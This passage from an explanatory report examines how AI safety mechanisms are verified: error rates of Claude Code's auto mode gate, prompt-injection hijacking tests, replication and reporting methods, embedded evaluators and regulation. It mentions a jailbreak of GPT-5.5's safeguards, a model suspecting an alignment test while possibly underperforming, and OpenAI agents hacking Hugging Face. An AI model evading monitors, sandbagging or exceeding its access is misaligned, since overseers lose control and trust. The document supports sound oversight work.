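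The 95% interval for the miss rate, 73.8% to 87.4%, is probably too narrow. It accounts for several actions coming from the same prompt but not for similarity between prompts, and the prompts about cancelling jobs repeat a few target lists in different words. Ji and colleagues also suggest that the gate is worse at catching precise unauthorised actions than broad ones, with miss rates of 94.4% when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it used the widest description. The published intervals for these two rates, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, overlap, although Ji and colleagues state that they do not. They treat this analysis as exploratory, and the mix of tasks explains some of the difference.

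The researchers also ran the prompts with the gate switched off. Claude completed 38 of 128 tasks safely without the gate and 42 with it. This measure reflects both kinds of error, because a false positive can stop a task that would have gone well. A gain of four tasks could easily be luck, so the study provides little evidence that the gate helps overall on this kind of work.

### Later tests of auto mode

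The figures from independent tests describe auto mode as of April 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, a British safety company, inserted attacks into real coding sessions and recommended improvements, which Anthropic made. It gives no error rates, so the figures here come from Anthropic. After the changes, Apollo tested the gate again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The gate caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

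Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that result combines the unseen attacks with those it had studied while making the changes. If the gate originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, its new miss rate on them would be 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or about 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks. Neither company gives the new false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the gate simply blocking more.

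The most favourable result comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios for hijacking an agent with hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if each attempt is counted separately and 4.1% if each scenario is counted once.

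But the gate had almost nothing to stop, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode switched off. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A drop from two to zero is no evidence that the gate works, though the low success rate without it is good evidence that the models resist these particular attacks. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

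The evaluation is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent gate. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts with full access and 42 of 720 with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. The gate therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, although OpenAI's model and gate together were clearly less secure than Anthropic's in this test.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a modified version of auto mode as a baseline for a rival approval system. This version keeps Anthropic's rules and instructions but uses gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier model, so its results can't confirm or refute Anthropic's error rates.

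Across the tests, auto mode's miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81%. The rate was low for artificial data leaks, Apollo's attacks, and the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers, 11% of which the gate missed. It was 17% for real overreach and about 70% when the danger depended on exactly what the user had authorised. For someone deciding whether to leave Claude unattended, the most relevant test is the one that most resembles the work Claude will do.

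### Harder cases and missing confirmations

Developers can fairly object that outsiders choose cases to break the mechanism. Ji and colleagues did this openly by placing authorised and forbidden targets side by side. Their 81% figure doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary programming, and they warn against using it that way. The objection is weaker when a developer makes a general claim. If the developer of the invented filter says it "blocks harmful requests", unusual but realistic harmful requests are a fair test of that claim.

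A hard test is easier to interpret if the same team also repeats the developer's easier one. Young's result of 91.0% on public prompts provides such a baseline for Qwen3Guard. Ji and colleagues had no baseline because Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' own sessions. Nobody outside the company can check whether Ji and colleagues' set-up would have missed about 17% of those actions.

Another objection is that failures are more likely to be published than confirmations. A paper showing that a well-known product fails most of the time attracts attention, while one showing that it works as advertised may never be written. This bias is hard to estimate for safety mechanisms, but an example shows how it would work. Suppose 20 teams each test a filter with a true miss rate of 5% on 100 harmful requests. There is a 73% chance that at least one team will find a miss rate of 9% or more.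 If only that team publishes, readers will think the filter misses about twice as many harmful requests as it does.

Luck of this kind can't explain the largest gaps. If the gate's true miss rate in the outside test were 17%, it would have missed about 15 of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked, but it missed 64. Selection can have a stronger effect if a team tries many kinds of cases and reports only the kind the mechanism handles worst. Outsiders, like developers, can guard against this suspicion by publishing their plan before they begin and reporting every kind of case they tried.

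Outside testers may have their own interests, as some are promoting a rival product and others work for the developer. Auto mode had low error rates in the tests that Anthropic helped arrange and high ones in the test it did not. The tests used cases too different to show whether Anthropic's involvement caused the gap. The outside studies are also not entirely independent of one another, since Zongjie Li and Shuai Wang worked on both the comparison of guardrails and the test of auto mode.

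Selective publication matters most for estimates of how common failures are, and much less when a study identifies a specific weakness that others can check. Auto mode's gate let through all 51 unauthorised file edits, and Anthropic's own description of the design explains why. That result stands regardless of how many other teams found no problems and didn't publish.

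## How to replicate a reported result

The quickest way to check a reported result is to recount the developer's own records. It takes more work for an outsider to rerun the developer's test or write a new one, and the most work to rebuild the mechanism from its published description. It makes sense to start with the recount, because a mistake in the counts may be enough to reject the result without new tests.

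### Four levels of checking

| Check | What the developer must release | What a matching result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the figures from released logs | The request, response and grader's verdict for every trial, including excluded runs | The published figures follow from the recorded outcomes |
| Rerun the released code and data | The logs, code, prompts, exact model version, threshold and other settings, and the grader with its instructions | The result does not depend on one lucky run or one team's computers |
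| Test the same mechanism on new data | A working copy or access to one, the threshold, and an account of how the developer chose the original cases | The claim extends beyond the original test cases |
| Rebuild the mechanism from its description | The training data or the recipe for making it, the base model and the training settings | The method works in other hands |

Recomputing and rerunning are reproductions, while new data and rebuilding count as replications.

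Recomputing a result from the logs requires no access to the model. It can catch errors like the one in the outside test of auto mode, where Ji and colleagues divided 13 false positives by all 44 actions instead of the 40 authorised ones. If the logs contain full responses, an outsider can also check the original grading by having people or another model grade the responses again.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators keep logs of the grader's work as well as the model's. It also recommends recording the model version, the company that served it, the code version and all settings, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. An outsider could then see how many runs came before the reported one. The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do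 and excludes tests of safeguards, but the same records would work for both.

Rerunning the invented filter's test would mean sending the same 320 requests again. If the filter gives the same score to the same text every time, a second perfect result is almost certain, so it can't lower the 2.5% upper bound on the miss rate.

A failed rebuild is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the people who rebuilt the mechanism. Ma and colleagues had this problem when they retrained published defences to compare with their own. Four of the defences worked on Llama 3.1 8B with their original settings, but at first none did better than the untrained model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One needed longer training and a higher learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. For another, only 32% of the answers that the training data marked as preferable were refusals, so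 the researchers switched to a part of the data where 89% were. A third failed because the researchers had departed from the published formula.

After the corrections, these four defences averaged between 64.6% and 85.7% safe responses, compared with 46.1% for the untrained model. If Ma and colleagues had stopped at the first attempt, they could have reported that all four were useless, which would have made their own defence look better. A fifth defence, SDGO, barely helped on either model. Ma and colleagues describe no correction for it, so readers can't tell whether SDGO is ineffective or also needed different settings.

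### Testing a proprietary mechanism

Companies seldom release a working copy of a filter that protects a commercial product. An assessor can still test the filter by sending new requests through the product's ordinary interface and recording the replies. This is inexpensive and needs little cooperation, but the company may change the filter during the test. The assessor also usually can't tell whether the filter blocked a request or the chatbot refused it. The company could solve both problems by keeping the filter unchanged until the test ends and reporting with each reply whether the filter blocked the request.

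With a sealed test set, the assessor writes the cases and keeps them secret, so the developer can't tune the mechanism to them. NIST, the American standards agency, has launched a programme called AITE that tests models on unseen data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will initially focus on models that process images as well as text. A sealed set stops being secret if the mechanism runs on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every case during the first test. The assessor then needs new cases for the next round, or an enforceable agreement that the developer will delete the old ones.

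Supervised access on site allows the most thorough test. An assessor working at the company can inspect the filter's scores and threshold, read the logs, and run the same requests with the filter switched off. The company still controls what the assessor can see, so the assessor's report should list any access the company refused.

### Fixing the plan in advance

An outsider who decides what counts as a failure after seeing the results can make a good mechanism look bad. Preregistration, or recording the plan before collecting data, limits this freedom. The International Network recommends that evaluators draft and approve both the experiments and the report of results before setting up the model for testing.

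A plan for checking the invented filter's false-positive rate might contain these entries:

- Claim: at the released threshold, the filter flags no more than 1.5% of harmless requests.
- Trial unit: one request, sent once, with every request taken from a different user.
- Sample size: 400 harmless requests.
- Grader: two people confirm that each request is harmless before the filter processes it, and the filter's log shows whether it flagged the request.
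- Stopping rule: the assessors run all 400 requests and analyse the results once. They retry a request that times out, and count a second time-out as a flag.
- Criterion: eight or more false positives contradict the developer's result.

If the filter's true false-positive rate is 3%, this test has about a 91% chance of finding at least eight false positives. At a true rate of 2%, the chance is only about 55%, so assessors who want to detect a smaller discrepancy need to test more requests.

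Assessors also need a few practice cases to check that their equipment works, and these should not count towards the result. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five cases for exploration, 70–80% of the data for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. That split suits evaluators searching for the prompts and settings that bring out a model's best performance, but someone replicating a finished filter has little to tune. Applying that split here would leave roughly 100 of the 400 requests for the final test, and a clean result on 100 requests can only support an upper bound of 3%.

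### The positive control

A test that finds no failures may be incapable of finding any. To rule this out, assessors need to run the same test on a positive control, a system they know fails, and count how many of its failures they detect.

The simplest control for the invented filter is the chatbot with the filter switched off. Suppose the chatbot then refuses 108 of the 120 harmful requests. If the assessors judge only the chatbot's final answers, 12 requests test the filter, and the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 2.5% to 22%. As a second control, the assessors could train a copy of the filter without any examples about poisons. If this copy also scores 120 out of 120, the test could not have revealed the same weakness in the real filter.

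Kaur points out that assessors also need to know how often the test reports failures in an acceptable system. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe systems instead, even five failed campaigns would multiply the odds by only 7.6. The five campaigns must also be independent, which means starting each one afresh with a different attacker or random seed and carrying nothing over.

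A deliberately damaged filter is an imperfect control because it may fail in more obvious ways than a real one, which would make the test seem more sensitive than it is. Kaur warns of a similar problem with models that behave differently when they detect a test, because the control may reveal failures that the real system hides.

### Comparing the two results

Suppose the assessors complete their plan and find three false positives in 400 requests, a rate of 0.75%. The developer found none in 200. A filter with a true rate of 0.75% would pass 200 harmless requests without an error about 22% of the time (0.9925^200), so the two results are compatible, but the replication disproves any claim that the filter never flags a harmless request. If both samples came from the same kind of traffic, the combined result of three in 600 gives an upper bound of about 1.3%, slightly lower than the developer's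 1.5%.

If the assessors instead find 20 false positives in 400, the results clearly conflict. A filter with a true rate of 5% would pass 200 requests without an error only about once in 28,500 tests.

That calculation treats the replication's 5% as exactly right, although it is also an estimate from a sample. A fairer comparison assumes that the rate was the same in both tests and asks how likely it is that all *k* errors would fall among the replication's 400 requests instead of the developer's 200:

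(400/600) × (399/599) × (398/598) × …, with one fraction for each error

| False positives in the replication | Chance that all would fall in the replication |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30% |
| 7 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 0.026%, or about 1 in 3,900 |

The chance drops below the usual 5% standard at eight false positives, so the plan set its criterion there. With 20 false positives, the fairer method gives a chance higher than 1 in 28,500, but luck is still very unlikely to explain the conflict.

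A small replication can also agree with the original result by chance. If the true false positive rate were 5%, a test with 40 harmless requests would still produce no false positives 13% of the time. Finding none in a test that small therefore adds little support to the original claim.

### Innocent causes of disagreement

If luck can't explain a gap, the assessors should check for differences between the two tests before blaming the mechanism. The International Network lists several technical causes, and changes to the filter or the grading can have the same effect:

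- The developer may have updated the model, the filter or the threshold since the original test.
- Another provider may run the same model in a different form. For example, it may limit the length of inputs or use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.
- The software may contain a fault or use the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's.
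- Responses can vary even at temperature 0, partly because providers process requests in batches.
- The two teams may have used different graders, or different definitions of a harmless request.
- The model may have noticed signs of a test in one set of requests.

Running the developer's original 200 requests through the assessors' set-up helps to narrow down why the two results differ. If the filter now flags ten of them, the filter or the set-up has probably changed. If it flags none, the assessors' new requests are probably harder, and it is then useful to check which set better resembles real users' requests.

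Assessors should make these checks whatever the result, because a fault can also make a replication agree with the reported result, as when a broken log records no flags. If assessors look for faults only after an unwelcome result, they will tend to correct only the mistakes that produce such results.

### A minimum reporting template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that developers would complete for each model and kind of harm when a test finds no failures. The table shows a shortened version, completed for the invented filter's 120 harmful requests.

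| Field | Entry for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm and the threat it represents | Empty |
| Test method, such as a fixed list or an adaptive campaign | Empty |
| Trial unit | Empty (probably one request) |
| Number of trials | 120 |
| Number of failures | 0 |
| Responses sampled per prompt | Empty |
| Correlation between trials, and effective sample size | Empty |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 2.47%, from the reader's own calculation |
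| Bound adjusted for related trials | Empty |
| Smallest difference the test should detect, and its power | Empty |
| Amount of evidence required, and why | Empty |
| Detection rate on a system known to fail, and on an acceptable one | Empty |
| Strength of the evidence, as a likelihood ratio | Empty |
| Claim that the result supports | Miss rate below 2.5% for similar requests, if trials are independent |
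| Similarity to real use | Empty |
| Consistency across rewordings, and results on new kinds of attack | Empty |
| Whether the failure may be too rare for this kind of test | Empty |

The developer supplied only two of these entries, and the reader can work out two more. They support only the weakest claim that Kaur recognises. The filter would have to catch 138 harmful requests without a miss just to double the odds that its miss rate is 0.5% rather than 1%.

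The template could lead developers to overstate their effective sample size by accident. In the paper's text, the formula for effective sample size uses a symbol for the number of related prompts in each group, but the template uses the same symbol for the number of responses sampled per prompt. A developer who took one response from each of 120 nearly identical prompts could therefore report an effective sample size of 120. The separate field for an adjusted bound would expose the problem only if the developer grouped the prompts correctly there.

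In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a broader standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed its 28 criteria in consultation with 23 experts. Reviewers give a report full, half or no credit on each criterion, and count only information in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search other documents.

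| Information | Kaur's template | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Exact numbers of failures and trials | Number of test items and summary scores |
| Uncertainty | Exact bound, and a bound adjusted for related trials | An uncertainty measure and the number of runs |
| Comparison | A system known to fail and an acceptable one | Human performance or another baseline |
| Grader | No field | Identity, method and agreement with other graders |
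| Model version and active safeguards | No field | Included |
| Sample test item | No field | Included, with redactions where necessary |
| False positives, filter threshold and latency | No field | Not included |

Kaur's fields show how much a clean result proves, while STREAM covers more of what an outsider needs to repeat the test. Neither standard was designed for a complete report on a safety filter, so a developer would have to add the last row.

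McCaslin and colleagues also warn that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can earn full credit if the developer describes it clearly. Similarly, a developer could fill in every field of Kaur's template for a test that used the wrong requests.

Official guidance is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge and asked for comments on what was missing. In July, a separate NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), proposed formats for the documents that developers publish about their systems.

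### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A list of prompts that got past a filter shows attackers how to do the same, and public test cases can end up in the training data of later models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, accepts both concerns but recommends openness by default. It suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer of the tested system.

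Most of the missing information about the invented filter would be safe to publish. Attackers gain almost nothing from learning how many templates the developer used, how many runs timed out or how often the grader agreed with people. When the prompts themselves are dangerous, ISED recommends describing how the evaluators created and checked them, perhaps with artificial examples. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. Readers must then trust the independent body, which is better than relying on the developer alone.

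The threshold is a harder case because an attacker who knows both the threshold and the score of each attempt can see which changes bring an attack closer to succeeding. A developer could reasonably give this information to assessors but not to the public.

ISED recommends protecting test sets by keeping part of the data secret. If a later model does much better on the public part than on the secret part, it has probably trained on the public cases. A small secret part may not be enough, because developers can use the public cases to generate many similar ones for training. ISED therefore argues for withholding a large share, though evaluators still disagree about how much. As the secret share grows, outsiders can check less by rerunning the test, so it becomes more important that someone independent holds the full set.

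Simple tests cost less to repeat than attacks by skilled people. In the plan for the invented filter, two people would need about 13 hours in total if each spent a minute on each of the 400 requests. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, repeating that work would cost about $87,000 before any rewards for successful attacks. The International Network advises starting with small runs to catch faults before paying for a full one. It acknowledges that outside evaluators may not be able to afford every recommended step, and leaves open which steps they should prioritize.

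A developer can make replication easier for outsiders by preparing the materials in advance. HOL's *Independent Validation Program* describes such a package for its product HOL Guard, with the test software, test cases, methods and known limitations. HOL promises to publish valid unfavourable results and to pay reviewers only for their time, whatever they find. It also keeps its own evidence separate and does not call a result independent until an outside party has produced it. In August 2026 the page still listed the replication package as "ready not sent", so the program had not yet produced any outside evidence about HOL Guard.

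## Who verifies, and under what rules

HOL promises to pay reviewers regardless of what they find, which removes one way for a developer to influence an outside test. But a developer can still exert influence by giving the assessor other business, limiting what the assessor sees, choosing the questions or blocking publication. No uniform rules cover these practices, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between companies and their assessors as lopsided.

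### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor that the developer owns is not independent. Payment is harder to judge, because somebody has to cover the cost. A fixed fee for one test creates little pressure to favor the developer if the developer pays it whatever the result. The pressure grows if the assessor hopes for more work or already earns money from the developer in other ways.

The consulting company Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest too, and Apollo Research excludes staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

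An assessor's access to a model determines which problems it can find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But Apollo could also read the model's written reasoning, and 52% of the samples contained signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the cases without the threat. An assessor who saw only the answers would have had no reason to report the near-perfect result with caution.

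The choice of test requests matters even when a government body does the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak worked across the malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. This is convincing evidence of a weakness, because OpenAI had no reason to choose requests that would make its safeguards look bad. If the institute had found no jailbreak, the result would have covered only the kinds of request that OpenAI chose.

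Who has the right to publish affects how readers should interpret good results. Suppose assessors test ten filters, four fail, and the developers allow only the six favourable reports to appear. Each published report may be accurate, but readers would see six passes and no failures.

### Five kinds of assessor

The main verification arrangements differ in who pays and what the developer still controls. They overlap, since an embedded evaluator can also be a paid contractor.

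| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode | Developer | May want to be hired again |
| Self-funded non-profit | Pilots that Anthropic is discussing | Assessor | Needs its own money and the developer's consent |
| Government institute | UK test of GPT-5.5's safeguards | Taxpayers | May depend on the developer for access or test material |
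| Embedded evaluator | Accenture at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI | Varies; Anthropic pays Accenture | Developer decides what the evaluator may see |
| Licensed auditor | Independent verification organisations, so far mainly a proposal | Developer | Competes for the companies it audits |

Checking a claim about one filter doesn't always require an embedded evaluator. A contractor or non-profit could run the planned test of the hypothetical filter on 400 harmless requests. Inside access matters more for finding out how many versions the developer tried, which runs it excluded and when it set the threshold.

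Embedded evaluators are essential for verifying claims about internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught earlier problems, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

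The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm claims about safety measures, but it recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves companies much discretion.

### Three proposals from September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it would bring outside evaluators into the company. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". Three documents published that month set out what such promises should mean.

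The first is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- Independence. A company should not own or govern its evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
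- Several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Transparency about methods, findings, access and contract terms. Evaluators can speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their evidence. The company can request redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
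- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, for unwelcome conclusions.
- The same access as highly privileged employees, including systems, data, offices and private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems to fail the first condition, unless the joint business group is too small to count as significant. The letter does not forbid companies from paying their evaluators. Several signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations and have experience of working without these terms. They also have an interest in the terms, because their organisations would benefit from wider access and safer funding.

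Some evaluators already follow related rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, builds on the Forum's earlier AEF-1 standard in all its assessments.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on the risk that models might secretly work against their developers. It proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and report publicly. This gives readers specific claims to check, but it also lets the developer influence what gets tested. For example, a developer that claims only that its filter stops requests in English might never have to show that it stops requests in Welsh. Apollo presents its principles as a minimum, and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

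OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, with its risks, conditions, assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines several such claims into a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. The invented developer's claim falls well short of the definition of a safety claim.

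OpenAI wants assessors to examine safety cases, test safeguards, measure dangerous capabilities and investigate serious incidents of misaligned behaviour. Testing safeguards is the most relevant of these to a single mechanism. It includes checking whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks, with "grey box" access, which means that assessors have only partial knowledge of the system. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that the principles also call for an agreed scope, transparent methods, and competent and independent assessors.

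| | AI Evaluator Forum | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to highly privileged employees | Equivalent to employees | Proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits |
| Questions | Evaluators cover a range of priority risks | Evaluators test the developer's claims | Both sides agree the scope |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions on listed grounds | Public reports on each assessment | After the company has had time to fix problems; it may request redactions |

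It is reasonable to give developers time to fix a problem before it is published if publication would help attackers, and evaluators of ordinary software commonly do this. But a report that describes only the repaired filter would hide the original failure, so readers need the results from before and after the repair, with dates.

None of the Forum's five conditions mentions trial counts or false-positive rates, and neither does Punto Informatico's summary of OpenAI's principles. OpenAI's playbook, published in May, asks evaluators to report the claim, the exact system and safeguards they tested, the number of attempts and retries, and their checks for distorted results. But it does not explicitly ask for the number of test cases, a confidence interval or the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

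### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records for that investigation.

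Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Wang said the firings sent other employees the message that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

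OpenAI disputes this. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

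Neither account can be checked from public evidence. OpenAI has not published what information it says the three mishandled, and their accounts describe private conversations. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

The case also shows a gap in the Forum's conditions, which protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention employees who help them. An evaluator with access to every file may still need staff to explain which files matter. Employees who fear for their jobs may say as little as possible, even when the company has authorised the conversation.

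### What OpenAI agreed in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims, quoted from OpenAI in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training did not reward subversion (working against the developer's controls), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

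None of these claims includes an error rate. One clear example could disprove the third, but no sample can fully confirm it. If Apollo checked 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, the upper bound on the rate of attempts would still be 0.1% of sessions by the rule of three, or 1,000 per million. If Apollo's method detected only half of all attempts, that bound would double.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so that readers would at least know evidence was missing.

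UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will have access only for the agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must authorise them. OpenAI can also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to test one of its monitoring systems. Of these projects, this one comes closest to testing a single safety mechanism. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.

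Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of another offer could influence Goodfire's judgement, though the refused one gives OpenAI no control over the company.

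Critics argue that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

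Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the programme itself, but agrees that the programme does not meet the September pledge. OpenAI has done well on the Forum's condition about using several organisations, but badly on the one about access. Apollo's right to describe what it could not check is valuable, but the rule about employee conversations gives OpenAI more control over publication than the Forum would allow.

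These first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they will provide little direct evidence about false positives from filters on public products.

### Laws, accords and unsupported claims

In late September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge covers a company's overall practice and does not require an outside test of every published error rate. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November programme.

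The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks. Annex XI requires technical documentation that includes the evaluation results, criteria and metrics. Regulators can request this documentation, but the Act does not require developers to publish all of it.

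These duties apply to the model and how its developer manages risk. A developer might have to document a filter as one of its precautions, but the Act sets no minimum number of trials or maximum false-positive rate for it. A company that sells only a small filter would usually fall outside the rules for the most powerful models. According to Tech Policy Press, a separate, voluntary code of practice describes when developers who sign it need independent assessments.

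California lawmakers have considered regulating AI assessors. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify whole AI models and applications. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither proposal would guarantee that anyone checks a developer's claim about one filter.

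Consumer-protection law comes closest to doing so. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had said the detector was trained on a wide range of material, but according to the FTC it was built for academic writing.

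The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order sets no minimum sample size and does not require an independent test. It binds only Workado, although other companies can see from it what the FTC expects.

In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which makes AI-based security scanners, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement prohibits Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and false-alarm rates.

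By the same standard, the invented developer could safely advertise that its filter caught all 120 harmful requests in a test, as long as its records supported the count and the advertisement didn't mislead people about what the test covered. "Blocks all harmful requests" would be much harder to defend, because a filter that misses 2.5% of harmful requests could also catch all 120. But regulators usually act after customers have relied on a claim, and they can investigate only a few claims.

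California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. According to ITPro, the suit concerns the company's conduct and safety culture, not the accuracy of a particular test result.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Some policy researchers want governments to license private organisations to verify AI systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, supports a version in which the government also sets the safety outcomes. Developers that choose to take part would gain some protection from liability if a verifier certified them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023.

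Supporters of licensed verifiers hope to separate technical facts from political decisions and to use competition to improve testing methods. A government would not need to employ every specialist itself, and a verifier that failed to enforce the standards could lose its licence.

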